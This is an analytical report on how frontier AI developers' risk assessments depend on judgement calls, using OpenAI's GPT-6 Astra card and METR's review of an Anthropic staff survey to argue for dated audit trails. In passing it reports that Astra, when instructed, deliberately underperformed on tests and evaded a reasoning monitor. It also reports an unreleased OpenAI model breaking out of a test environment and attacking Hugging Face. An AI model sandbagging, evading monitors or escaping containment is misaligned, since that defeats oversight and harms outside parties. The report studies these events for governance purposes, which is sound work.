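# Audit trails for the judgement calls behind frontier model risk assessments

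## Which parts of a frontier model risk assessment rest on judgement, and what would an audit trail of them be?

Companies that build frontier models, the most advanced AI models, assess each new one for severe risks before releasing it. They look mainly at whether it could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or mount serious cyberattacks, and whether it might act against the wishes of the people running it. Part of the assessment is testing, and the rest is people's judgement about what to test and what the results mean.

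The tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, measure whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as finding the mistake in a virology protocol. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. Developers set out their thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on how they assess and limit severe risks. The first frameworks appeared in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy.

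System cards and safety cases deal with specific models. A system card accompanies a release and describes the model's development, testing and safeguards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is an outside review of one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough" for a stated use, and suggests that developers could use safety cases to explain how they met the more subjective parts of their frameworks.

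A judgement call is a decision in a risk assessment that a person or group must make because the test results do not settle it.

### From threat scenario to release

The biological assessment of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows where these judgement calls fall. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses two thresholds. A model is "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

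Assessors first have to decide which threats to consider. OpenAI hypothesises (its own word) that one of the main things holding novices back is a lack of laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that comes from doing the work. It also wrote three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, which it does not publish because the details might help an attacker. If novices get stuck elsewhere, such as in obtaining materials, the tests measure the wrong thing however carefully OpenAI runs them.

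The tests then need pass marks. OpenAI uses four laboratory tests for the High threshold and takes the pass marks from the scores of human experts, in three cases from the expert at roughly the 80th percentile. Choosing the 80th percentile rather than the median is a judgement. The Critical threshold has no comparable human baseline. In one of its tests, the model must predict how small mutations change the function of a human protein. OpenAI set the pass mark at an R² of 0.60 (1 would mean perfect prediction) after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting such a mark is difficult. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI's account of the test doesn't include how far the experts disagreed or what the discussions changed.

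A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless the testers drew out its full performance, a process called elicitation. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more. Assessors have to guess how much more, and the amount can be large. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) more than doubled the standard scaffold's score on one test. A model could also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. This doesn't prove that Astra underperforms without being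 told to, but whoever signs off on a low score has to judge whether it might have.

Assessors then have to turn a set of scores into a yes or a no. Astra scored above the mark on three of the four High tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. It states no rule for how many of the four a model must pass. In cybersecurity the evidence was more mixed. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold there is to develop working exploits, without human help, for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra took 29 hours to break into a build of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. A panel that read "many" and "hardened" more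 strictly could have decided otherwise, so judgement does not always favour the lenient answer.

Developers mostly use words to say how likely harm is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition of its periodic report on the overall risk from its models, has headings that call one kind of hidden misalignment (a model pursuing ends its developer did not intend) "very unlikely" and another harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated". In September Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Buhl and colleagues instead use numbers in an illustrative safety case, where an event that kills a thousand people is an unacceptable risk if its yearly chance is one in ten million or more. Two people who both call a risk "low" could give very different numbers for it.

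Deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient is another judgement. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that a safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether 82.9% is enough depends on how often an attacker can try and how much each answer would help them. OpenAI argues that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so one leaked answer matters less, but it also presents this as a hypothesis.

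The decision to release comes last. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on the safeguards and the leadership decides. A company's safety framework does not always determine the result. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to a small number of partners, and noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction.

### How to count a refusal

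In the Astra assessment, OpenAI counts a model's refusal to answer a capability test question as a success, and the effect of this judgement call is visible in the numbers. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, so when a model declines a question, the tester cannot tell whether it could have answered. The results of the four High tests are as follows.

| Test | Pass mark | Score as answered | Score with refusals as successes |
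|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The rule for counting refusals changes the verdict only on the tacit knowledge test. That test has 60 questions and a mark of 48, or 80%. The scores correspond to 38 successes when refusals count as failures and 54 under the other rule, a difference of about 16 refused or evaded questions. SecureBio, working on the same model, leaves refused questions out of the count. If all 16 were refusals, its rule would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%, which is also above the mark. Of the three rules, only counting refusals as failures puts Astra below the mark.

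Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, uses this example to argue that value choices pass as technical method. On this view, when OpenAI counts refusals as successes, it chooses to risk crediting the model with an ability it lacks rather than risk missing one it has. That choice is easy to defend in a test meant to catch danger, since overestimating the model leads to some unnecessary safeguards, while underestimating it could put a dangerous model into wide use without the safeguards it needs.

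Martino Lena also complains that nothing in the card marks the choice as more than technical. This is only partly right. OpenAI explains that it uses the rule to get a conservative upper bound on performance, and it prints both scores, so a reader who dislikes the rule can set it aside. It adds that it used the same rule in earlier system cards, which is some evidence that nobody picked the rule to suit Astra's results. But OpenAI doesn't say in the card who settled on the rule, whether anyone preferred another, or what it would have concluded if two tests had been above the mark instead of three. Its conclusion would probably have been the same, because it had already put the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the High category.

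Under this rule, a model that refused every question would score 100%, so the more cautious a developer makes its models, the less the adjusted score reveals about their ability. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to its safety training. The upper bound also accounts only for refusals, not for weak prompting or deliberately wrong answers. The cleaner solution is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and OpenAI reports results from such a version on its Critical tests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should publish results from both before and after safety training because either alone can mislead.

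### When models saturate the tests

These assessments have always relied on judgement, but they now rely on it more because of how the tests work. Most tests are easier than the dangerous tasks they stand for. A model that cannot troubleshoot a published protocol is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through making a weapon, so failing the test is good evidence of safety. Passing it is much weaker evidence of danger, because the real task is harder. Once a model saturates a test, scoring so high that the result no longer separates it from a stronger model, the developer has lost its evidence of safety without gaining proof of danger. *Safety Cases* (2024) anticipated this problem, rating the argument from failed tests as potentially strong where the safety margin is large, but weak for systems able to do much of the cognitive work that people do.

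Anthropic's 2026 system cards document the change. By February, Claude Opus 4.6's benchmark scores had roughly reached the level at which they could no longer rule out Anthropic's next threshold for automated AI research on their own. The company still ruled it out, relying mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of its own staff. In April it concluded that catastrophic risks from Claude Mythos Preview remained low and wrote, "This determination involves judgment calls." Many of its most objective tests were saturated, so it had turned to trends in performance, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and to reports from internal users, which it called inherently subjective. In June it judged that Mythos 5 stayed below its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

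Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing that its conclusion rests on judgement, but the disclosure does not let anyone check that judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, calls the threshold decisions "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz thinks most of them turn out well, but rejects the one on automated research outright. Even on novel weapons, where Mowshowitz agrees with the decision, the commentary asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* likewise asks companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds.

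Using outside evaluators does not remove the difficulty. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests frontier models, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one strong test result and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could also review and edit the published summary, which METR wrote and signed off. METR discloses all of this, so readers can decide how much to discount the verdict. Developers rarely disclose as much about how they made their own judgements.

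### What an audit trail is, and who sees it

An audit trail is a set of dated records, made at the time, that let an outsider reconstruct how the assessors reached a conclusion. A judgement record is the entry for a single judgement call. For the refusal rule, it might show that a named team chose the rule on a certain date, before anyone had seen Astra's scores, that one member wanted to exclude refusals instead, and that the choice moved one test's score across its mark. The date matters because a justification written after the decision can be sincere and still leave out the doubts people had before it.

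Such records can exist without being public, so it helps to distinguish three layers, the innermost of which is the internal record. OpenAI's advisory group and leadership used an internal Safeguards Report in deciding on Astra. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's evaluation teams wrote a capabilities report and a separate team criticised it before the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decided.

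A regulator may see some of this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, could only engage informally with developers until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations. In California, METR notes, large developers must send a state office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries contain much less than the records behind them.

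The public sees the least detail. The safeguards section of the Astra card summarises the internal report and omits details that OpenAI considers unsuitable for disclosure, such as information useful to attackers. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines cards and reports from four developers, warns that when the steps from measurement to safety claim break down, the reader has "only partial traceability to the decision record". Some of the withholding is plainly right, but the danger of publishing a pathogen scenario is no reason to withhold from a regulator the number of people who thought the scenario unrealistic.

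### Process and outcome

An audit trail helps in assessing the process behind a judgement, meaning whether the people who made it had the relevant evidence, gave reasons, dealt with objections and followed their own rules. It helps much less in assessing whether they were right, for example whether Astra really cannot help an expert design a new pathogen. Even a careful group can be wrong because nobody yet knows how to test for the ability in question, and a group can also be right by luck after a careless process.

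Experience eventually settles the second question for most products, but it hardly does for rare catastrophes. Suppose a developer calls a risk very low when it is really 1% a year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%, so a decade without one would barely distinguish a good assessment from a bad one. The model would also be long obsolete by then. A regulator who wants to know soon whether a judgement deserves trust has to look largely at how the developer reached it.

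A good process is still not sufficient. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must argue that the system is safe enough, not just prove that a procedure was followed. They also report the criticism that safety cases can create false assurance, and extensive judgement records could do the same. Regulators therefore still need evidence about the model itself, including from their own tests. The records help them find where a conclusion depended on somebody's opinion and ask that person about it.

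## What did an outside reviewer find when it examined one staff survey?

In the spring of 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and development (R&D), in which Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. That conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR obtained the survey questions and a partial account of how some answers had changed, and learned that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

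### Why Anthropic asked its staff

The worry about automated R&D is that a model able to do researchers' work could advance weapons, or AI itself, faster than anyone could manage the consequences. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its threshold for this risk was a model that could do the entire job of an entry-level remote researcher.

Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the tests that used to rule this ability out. It scored 0.612 on a suite of tasks modelled on Anthropic's own research, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled the ability out. On another task, it sped up low-level code 427-fold with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. The model stayed below the threshold on a few tests, including one where it fixed about 21 of 45 hard software bugs and the threshold was half.

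Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether three months of work on scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, a grade it calls L4. For the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had surveyed 18 of the heaviest users of its coding tool, and none of them thought it could do the job. This time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure teams, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about it.

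Anthropic did not decide in advance how many "yes" answers would show that a model was over the threshold. It wrote in the system card that it would broadly expect such a model to get many, from most or all parts of the company.

### From five to none

Eleven of the 16 said a replacement was unlikely within three months, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Several of these last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a "yes". Anthropic gives the examples of respondents who doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or who reported that it hardly sped up their own work. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

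The system card then lists the result as 0 of 16, alongside the first answers. In the Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It left out the first answers there but referred readers to the part of the system card that includes them.

Anthropic's explanation for the changed answers is plausible. "Replacing an entry-level researcher" can mean doing the tasks such a person gets, or doing the job for months, with its vague instructions and shifting priorities. Anthropic meant the second. An employee who thinks the model could replace a colleague but cannot manage a week's work probably had the first meaning in mind. It was reasonable to follow up with employees, and Anthropic published the original split when it could have withheld it. It also called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any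 previous model", and still wrote the report on sabotage risks that crossing the threshold would have required.

Anthropic went back only to the people who had said "yes", so its checks could lower the count but not raise it. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too, perhaps by imagining a stricter test than Anthropic intended. Anthropic doesn't report looking for the opposite contradiction, such as someone who answered "unlikely" but reported an enormous gain in productivity. (Estimates ranged from 30% to 700%.) In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary from February, Zvi Mowshowitz wondered whether the five conversations amounted to a reminder of how important it was not to say yes. All the changes went one way, but discussion can move people towards the truth or away from it, so this doesn't settle whether Mowshowitz or Anthropic is right.

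METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR this in correspondence, and neither of Anthropic's own documents mentioned it. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, and it would be a good reason to discard the original "yes", but the person would then have given no answer, and Anthropic had counted a "no". METR suggested a more accurate summary, in which one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

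The error matters because Anthropic presented the result as unanimous, and the one person whose view nobody had established had first leaned towards "yes". It affects only one answer, though, and 15 out of 15 is still a lopsided result.

### METR's other objections

Most of the problems METR found would have remained even if Anthropic had counted correctly. METR grades issues as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant one adds meaningful uncertainty to a claim without overturning the conclusion, and a critical one would probably overturn it. METR did not rate any of the issues as critical.

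| Issue | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as "unlikely" | Significant |
| The lowest available answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge how much AI helps them and what a model could do at its best | Significant |
| AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
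| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| The Risk Report omitted the word "modest" when describing the scaffolding improvements | Minor |

The most damaging objection to the survey's design is that the lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low, the survey would have produced the same unanimous "unlikely". Mowshowitz had made a similar point in February, arguing that even a 10% chance should be enough to treat the model as over the threshold, since the exercise was meant to rule the threshold out. METR recommends adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

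The survey's framing was a less serious problem, but it pushed answers in the same direction. Anthropic called the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after AI Safety Level 4, the level it associated with this threshold. At the top, it told respondents that the survey was one of its main inputs on ruling that level out or in. It put the key question in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR does not object to telling people what a survey is for, but an employee who read all this would have known which answer was inconvenient.

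The sample of 16 was also small. If about 17% of Anthropic's technical staff held the opposite view, even a random sample of 16 people answering sincerely would all say "no" one time in 20. A larger sample would fix that, but it would not help if staff are poor judges of the question. METR doubts that they are good judges, because its randomised trials on software developers made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their work. It has even less confidence in people's guesses about the upper limits of a model they have barely used.

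METR rates each fault separately, and several look forgivable on their own. Together they are worse, because the wording, the one-sided follow-up and the coarse lowest answer option all make a reassuring result more likely. METR's overall verdict, that the survey provides little evidence about the level of risk, is therefore harsher than its individual ratings.

The survey may also have measured the wrong thing. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to replace an entry-level researcher is certainly unable to automate all the work of advancing a field. METR replies that the danger could arrive without full automation. In its example, AI systems do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse all the results, while people still choose the overall direction of the research. Progress could become dramatically faster, and an employee could still truthfully answer that the model had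 not replaced anyone. This objection seems right, and no improvement to the answer options would address it.

### Why METR still agreed

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the Risk Report. METR had run its own evaluations of the model, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately sent METR further material, including an analysis of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found meaningful but not sufficient by itself. With only the report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It would also have asked for much more information and might have raised some of its ratings to critical.

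METR is "uncertain" whether Anthropic's finding about the model's abilities is enough to consider the risk low, yet it agrees that the risk is very low. These ratings are compatible because METR can agree with the conclusion without being sure that this finding is enough to support it.

METR's agreement doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds in February. When Anthropic made its decision, it didn't yet have the evidence of months of uneventful public use. A regulator reviewing a similar judgement before release wouldn't have such evidence either. It would have only saturated tests, a weak survey and whatever else the company chose to share.

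### What METR could and could not see

The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement to the report. The supplement contained an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster AI research, the list of survey questions and details about the follow-ups. The METR team could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April.

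On 27 April METR delivered two versions of its review. The original covers the report as Anthropic had published it, and the updated version assumes that Anthropic would make certain corrections. METR had done the same in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks. This is a good arrangement because the original still shows readers that the miscount was a significant issue. The updated version mentions the miscount only in a footnote and an appendix, and its summary doesn't criticise how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR recommends reading the original.

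A nondisclosure agreement with METR let Anthropic redact sensitive information from the review, and Anthropic could also veto its publication. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on external review, but METR describes the veto as part of piloting the process and wants Anthropic to be limited to redactions in future. Anthropic redacted nothing and did not use the veto. It had also let METR announce that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. A veto can still make a reviewer more cautious, but this review does not look especially cautious, because its main finding is that the evidence was inadequate.

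METR could find the miscount because Anthropic had kept and shared records of the survey. The system card included the first answers, so any reader could see that five people had moved. Anthropic had published the 50% cut-off, but METR needed the list of questions to see the exact wording of the answers and the leading phrases around them. Anthropic also knew what had happened with each of the five, since it told METR that one of them never answered. If Anthropic had kept only the final tally of 0 out of 16, METR would have had nothing to compare it with.

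METR also saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, not the conversations themselves. It saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it could not check. Anthropic had contacted them by direct message, so word-for-word records probably existed. From those records, METR could have seen whether the questioner explained the threshold neutrally, and whether people changed their minds because of a clearer definition or because somebody had asked.

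Later requests could not have recovered some of the other missing information. Nobody had asked the 16 for a percentage, so METR could not tell a respondent who thought 45% from one who thought 1%. Nobody had followed up with the 11. METR also wanted to know what kind of access each person had had to the model and for how long, which affects how much weight an opinion deserves. METR had Anthropic's internal review of the report but does not mention whether anybody inside the company had already questioned the survey.

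### The correction and the later models

It is unclear whether Anthropic corrected the Risk Report. When METR (2026) announced the review on 8 May, it wrote that it still expected an updated version. A copy on Anthropic's website still has the original sentence about "none of the participants" and lacks the word "modest", but that could be an outdated file. The copy has no list of changes to show whether a correction was made. Anthropic does keep such a list for the Opus 4.6 system card, where it noted a benchmark score changing from 70.7% to 70.6%.

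Anthropic has revised February's conclusions in other ways. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company retroactively changed its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. It did so because of a gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that for eleven months Anthropic had not run its blocking filters on traffic from contractors who give feedback on its models.

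Anthropic ran the survey again for Claude Mythos Preview in April, while METR's review was still going on. One of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall "with a clarifying dialogue, as they did in the last model release", but it did not hold one. Readers therefore got the first answers unaltered, which is an improvement, but Anthropic still discounted them because of the same follow-ups that METR was criticising.

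Anthropic concluded that the results were consistent with Mythos Preview not being a replacement. Mowshowitz asked the more useful question of whether they were inconsistent with its being one, and they hardly were. Anthropic has now reached the same verdict with no "yes" answers for Opus 4.5, with five that became none for Opus 4.6, and with one "yes" and four answers that put the chance at even for Mythos Preview. It has not said what result would have led to the opposite verdict.

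By then Anthropic relied less on the survey, partly because it had changed the threshold. To reach it, a model now had to be able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. The second condition partly addresses METR's point about acceleration. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview fell short mainly because the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. It called this a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking to employees and watching how research was going, and admitted that its basis was "inherently difficult" to make legible.

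Anthropic tried to convey that basis with three examples of the model's failures. In one, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments at the end of an optimisation task, most of them repeats of identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. A competent human researcher would not do this, so the example is persuasive. But Anthropic picked the examples, and three cannot show how often such failures happen. The judgement was also harder to check than the survey had been. METR caught the survey's miscount because there were 16 separate answers to count, and one officer's overall impression can't be checked that way.

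In May Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview, so that release did not take the question further. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D "low", up from "very low" in February's summary table, and ai.rud.is found that it expressed noticeably less conviction in the new rating. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

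The August report also includes scores for how well models substitute for Anthropic's researchers, which give outsiders something firmer to question than an impression. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for "Model 2", a stronger internal model. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't intend to release Model 2, so outsiders will not get the months of public use that reassured METR about Opus 4.6. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote.

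## What do AI companies say they write down about these decisions?

METR could catch the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic had kept the first answers and some record of the follow-ups. Anthropic's current policy doesn't require it to keep either. In their safety frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI explain in some detail who decides whether a model is safe enough, and both promise written reasons. Neither company promises to record what the people involved thought before they reached a decision, and Google doesn't either.

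### The frameworks in force

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since, with version 3.4 taking effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April, the fourth version since May 2024.

OpenAI has two documents. The main one, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), contains its capability thresholds and its rules for making decisions. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company means to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. When OpenAI published it in May 2026, the company called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness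 Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework's thresholds to classify Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published frameworks, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. A company can have a framework without committing to record its judgements, as Google's example shows.

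### Who prepares, who advises and who decides

Anthropic gives the fullest account of its procedure. Its subject-matter experts carry out the assessment and draft the Risk Report. Anthropic then asks for criticism from its own staff and usually from trusted outsiders. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing or releasing models. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

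The board and the Trust usually receive the decision after the two executives have made it. They have to approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. This exception is sensible because competitive pressure makes that argument tempting.

The procedure applies to Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. New models often come out in between. Anthropic promises to publish a separate analysis if one is significantly more capable than the models it has already analysed, but the policy doesn't require the drafting and feedback steps for that analysis. The judgement in June that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, for example, appeared in a system card. Anthropic may well follow similar steps for system cards, as it did for Claude Opus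 4.6, but the current policy requires only that the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the relevant decisions.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group receives a Capabilities Report with test results and anything that should affect how the group interprets them. A Safeguards Report covers the ways a model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the risk that remains. The group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, can conclude that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

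OpenAI doesn't say in either framework who writes the two reports. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that senior staff are responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. During the dispute, OpenAI added that these staff report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, whom it had not previously named in this role. Responsibilities like these can change within months, so a judgement record needs to name the people as well as the team.

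The leadership appoints the advisory group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a "decision" of the group could reflect broad agreement or the chair's view alone. The leadership can also act without the group, which, in the framework's words, cannot "filibuster".

Google has published much less detail. It has disclosed that a forum at Google DeepMind called Launch Review approves model releases. A researcher at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, reviewed Google's safety framework in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) and found its new section on governance lacking in substance. Google writes there that it allocates responsibilities and has procedures for escalating problems, but it doesn't specify who makes which decisions, how escalation works or who can block a release. These details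 would not be hard to add, since METR (2025) has released a template framework into the public domain with a section on defining responsibilities.

### Reasons and evidence

OpenAI makes the most direct commitment to keeping records. It promises to document the relevant reports the advisory group receives and the group's "decision and reasoning". An auditor with access to these records would know what evidence the group had, which is a large part of what an audit trail needs.

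This commitment does not cover the final decision, though. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendation, and the Preparedness Framework does not explicitly require it to record internally why. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, possibly with redactions. In its newer governance framework, it also promises to document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification "may no longer hold".

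Those conditions could be very useful to a reviewer. For example, OpenAI could record that it accepts Astra's biological risk only as long as attackers need repeated, tailored help. Evidence that an attacker had succeeded after one leaked answer would then be a clear reason to reopen the decision. Without such a record, OpenAI could more easily treat that evidence as just one more consideration to weigh.

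OpenAI does not specify how detailed the reasons must be. In both frameworks, it describes the decision about a threshold as a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. A group could record little more than that it made such a judgment and still say it had documented its reasoning. OpenAI does say that it sets in advance the scores that indicate a possible threshold crossing, so a dated record could confirm that nobody changed them after seeing the results.

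Anthropic puts its reasons in the Risk Report. The report has to include the criteria for choosing which threats to assess, the results of evaluations and, "as appropriate", other evidence the company considered. It also has to give the reasoning about each threat and explain why the benefits justify the risks. Under these rules Anthropic would normally report that it had surveyed its staff, but it would not have to report or keep the answers people gave before a follow-up conversation changed them.

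One of Anthropic's provisions requires more than the usual statement of reasons. If the company starts using a sufficiently risky model internally between two Risk Reports, it must discuss in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given new information. Reviewing old judgements like this is one of the few ways to learn from them. It works much better if someone wrote down the original reasons, since people tend to misremember how confident they were.

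An internal record has already been of some use to Anthropic. In a review of its policy's first year, published in October 2024 and still on its updates page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. It had disclosed the problem in its internal Capability Report. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was low, but it began tracking such gaps systematically and concluded that it needed a better process for monitoring its own compliance.

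Whether Google has to make a written argument, called a safety case, depends on the result of the assessment. When a model reaches one of Google's main capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, a safety case informs its assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. When Google judges that a model has reached none of its thresholds, it considers the risk acceptable, and its description of the process doesn't require a safety case for that conclusion. Yet this is the judgement for which an auditor most needs written reasons, because if it is mistaken, the later checks never happen.

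Some important judgements may never reach the bodies whose reasoning the companies document. In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. Whoever made that estimate may not have thought of it as a safety decision. The Preparedness Framework mainly covers deployments, though OpenAI can assess a model earlier if it expects the model to be dangerous. It isn't clear that a choice about monitoring during a test would have gone to the advisory group, and people who underestimated a model would not send it there early.

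OpenAI now wants documentation to begin sooner. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) should continue without structured safety documentation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still writing the framework that would turn these practices into rules.

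### First views and dissent

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commits to recording what each person judged before the discussion, and Google doesn't mention it in its account of how it manages risk. Suppose nine people on an advisory group consider whether a model has crossed a threshold. In one case, all nine think from the start that it hasn't. In another, five initially think that it has, but three of them change their minds after the chair speaks. OpenAI could describe both cases in the same words, as a decision that the model had not crossed the threshold, with the same reasons, even though a regulator would want to ask very different questions about the second.

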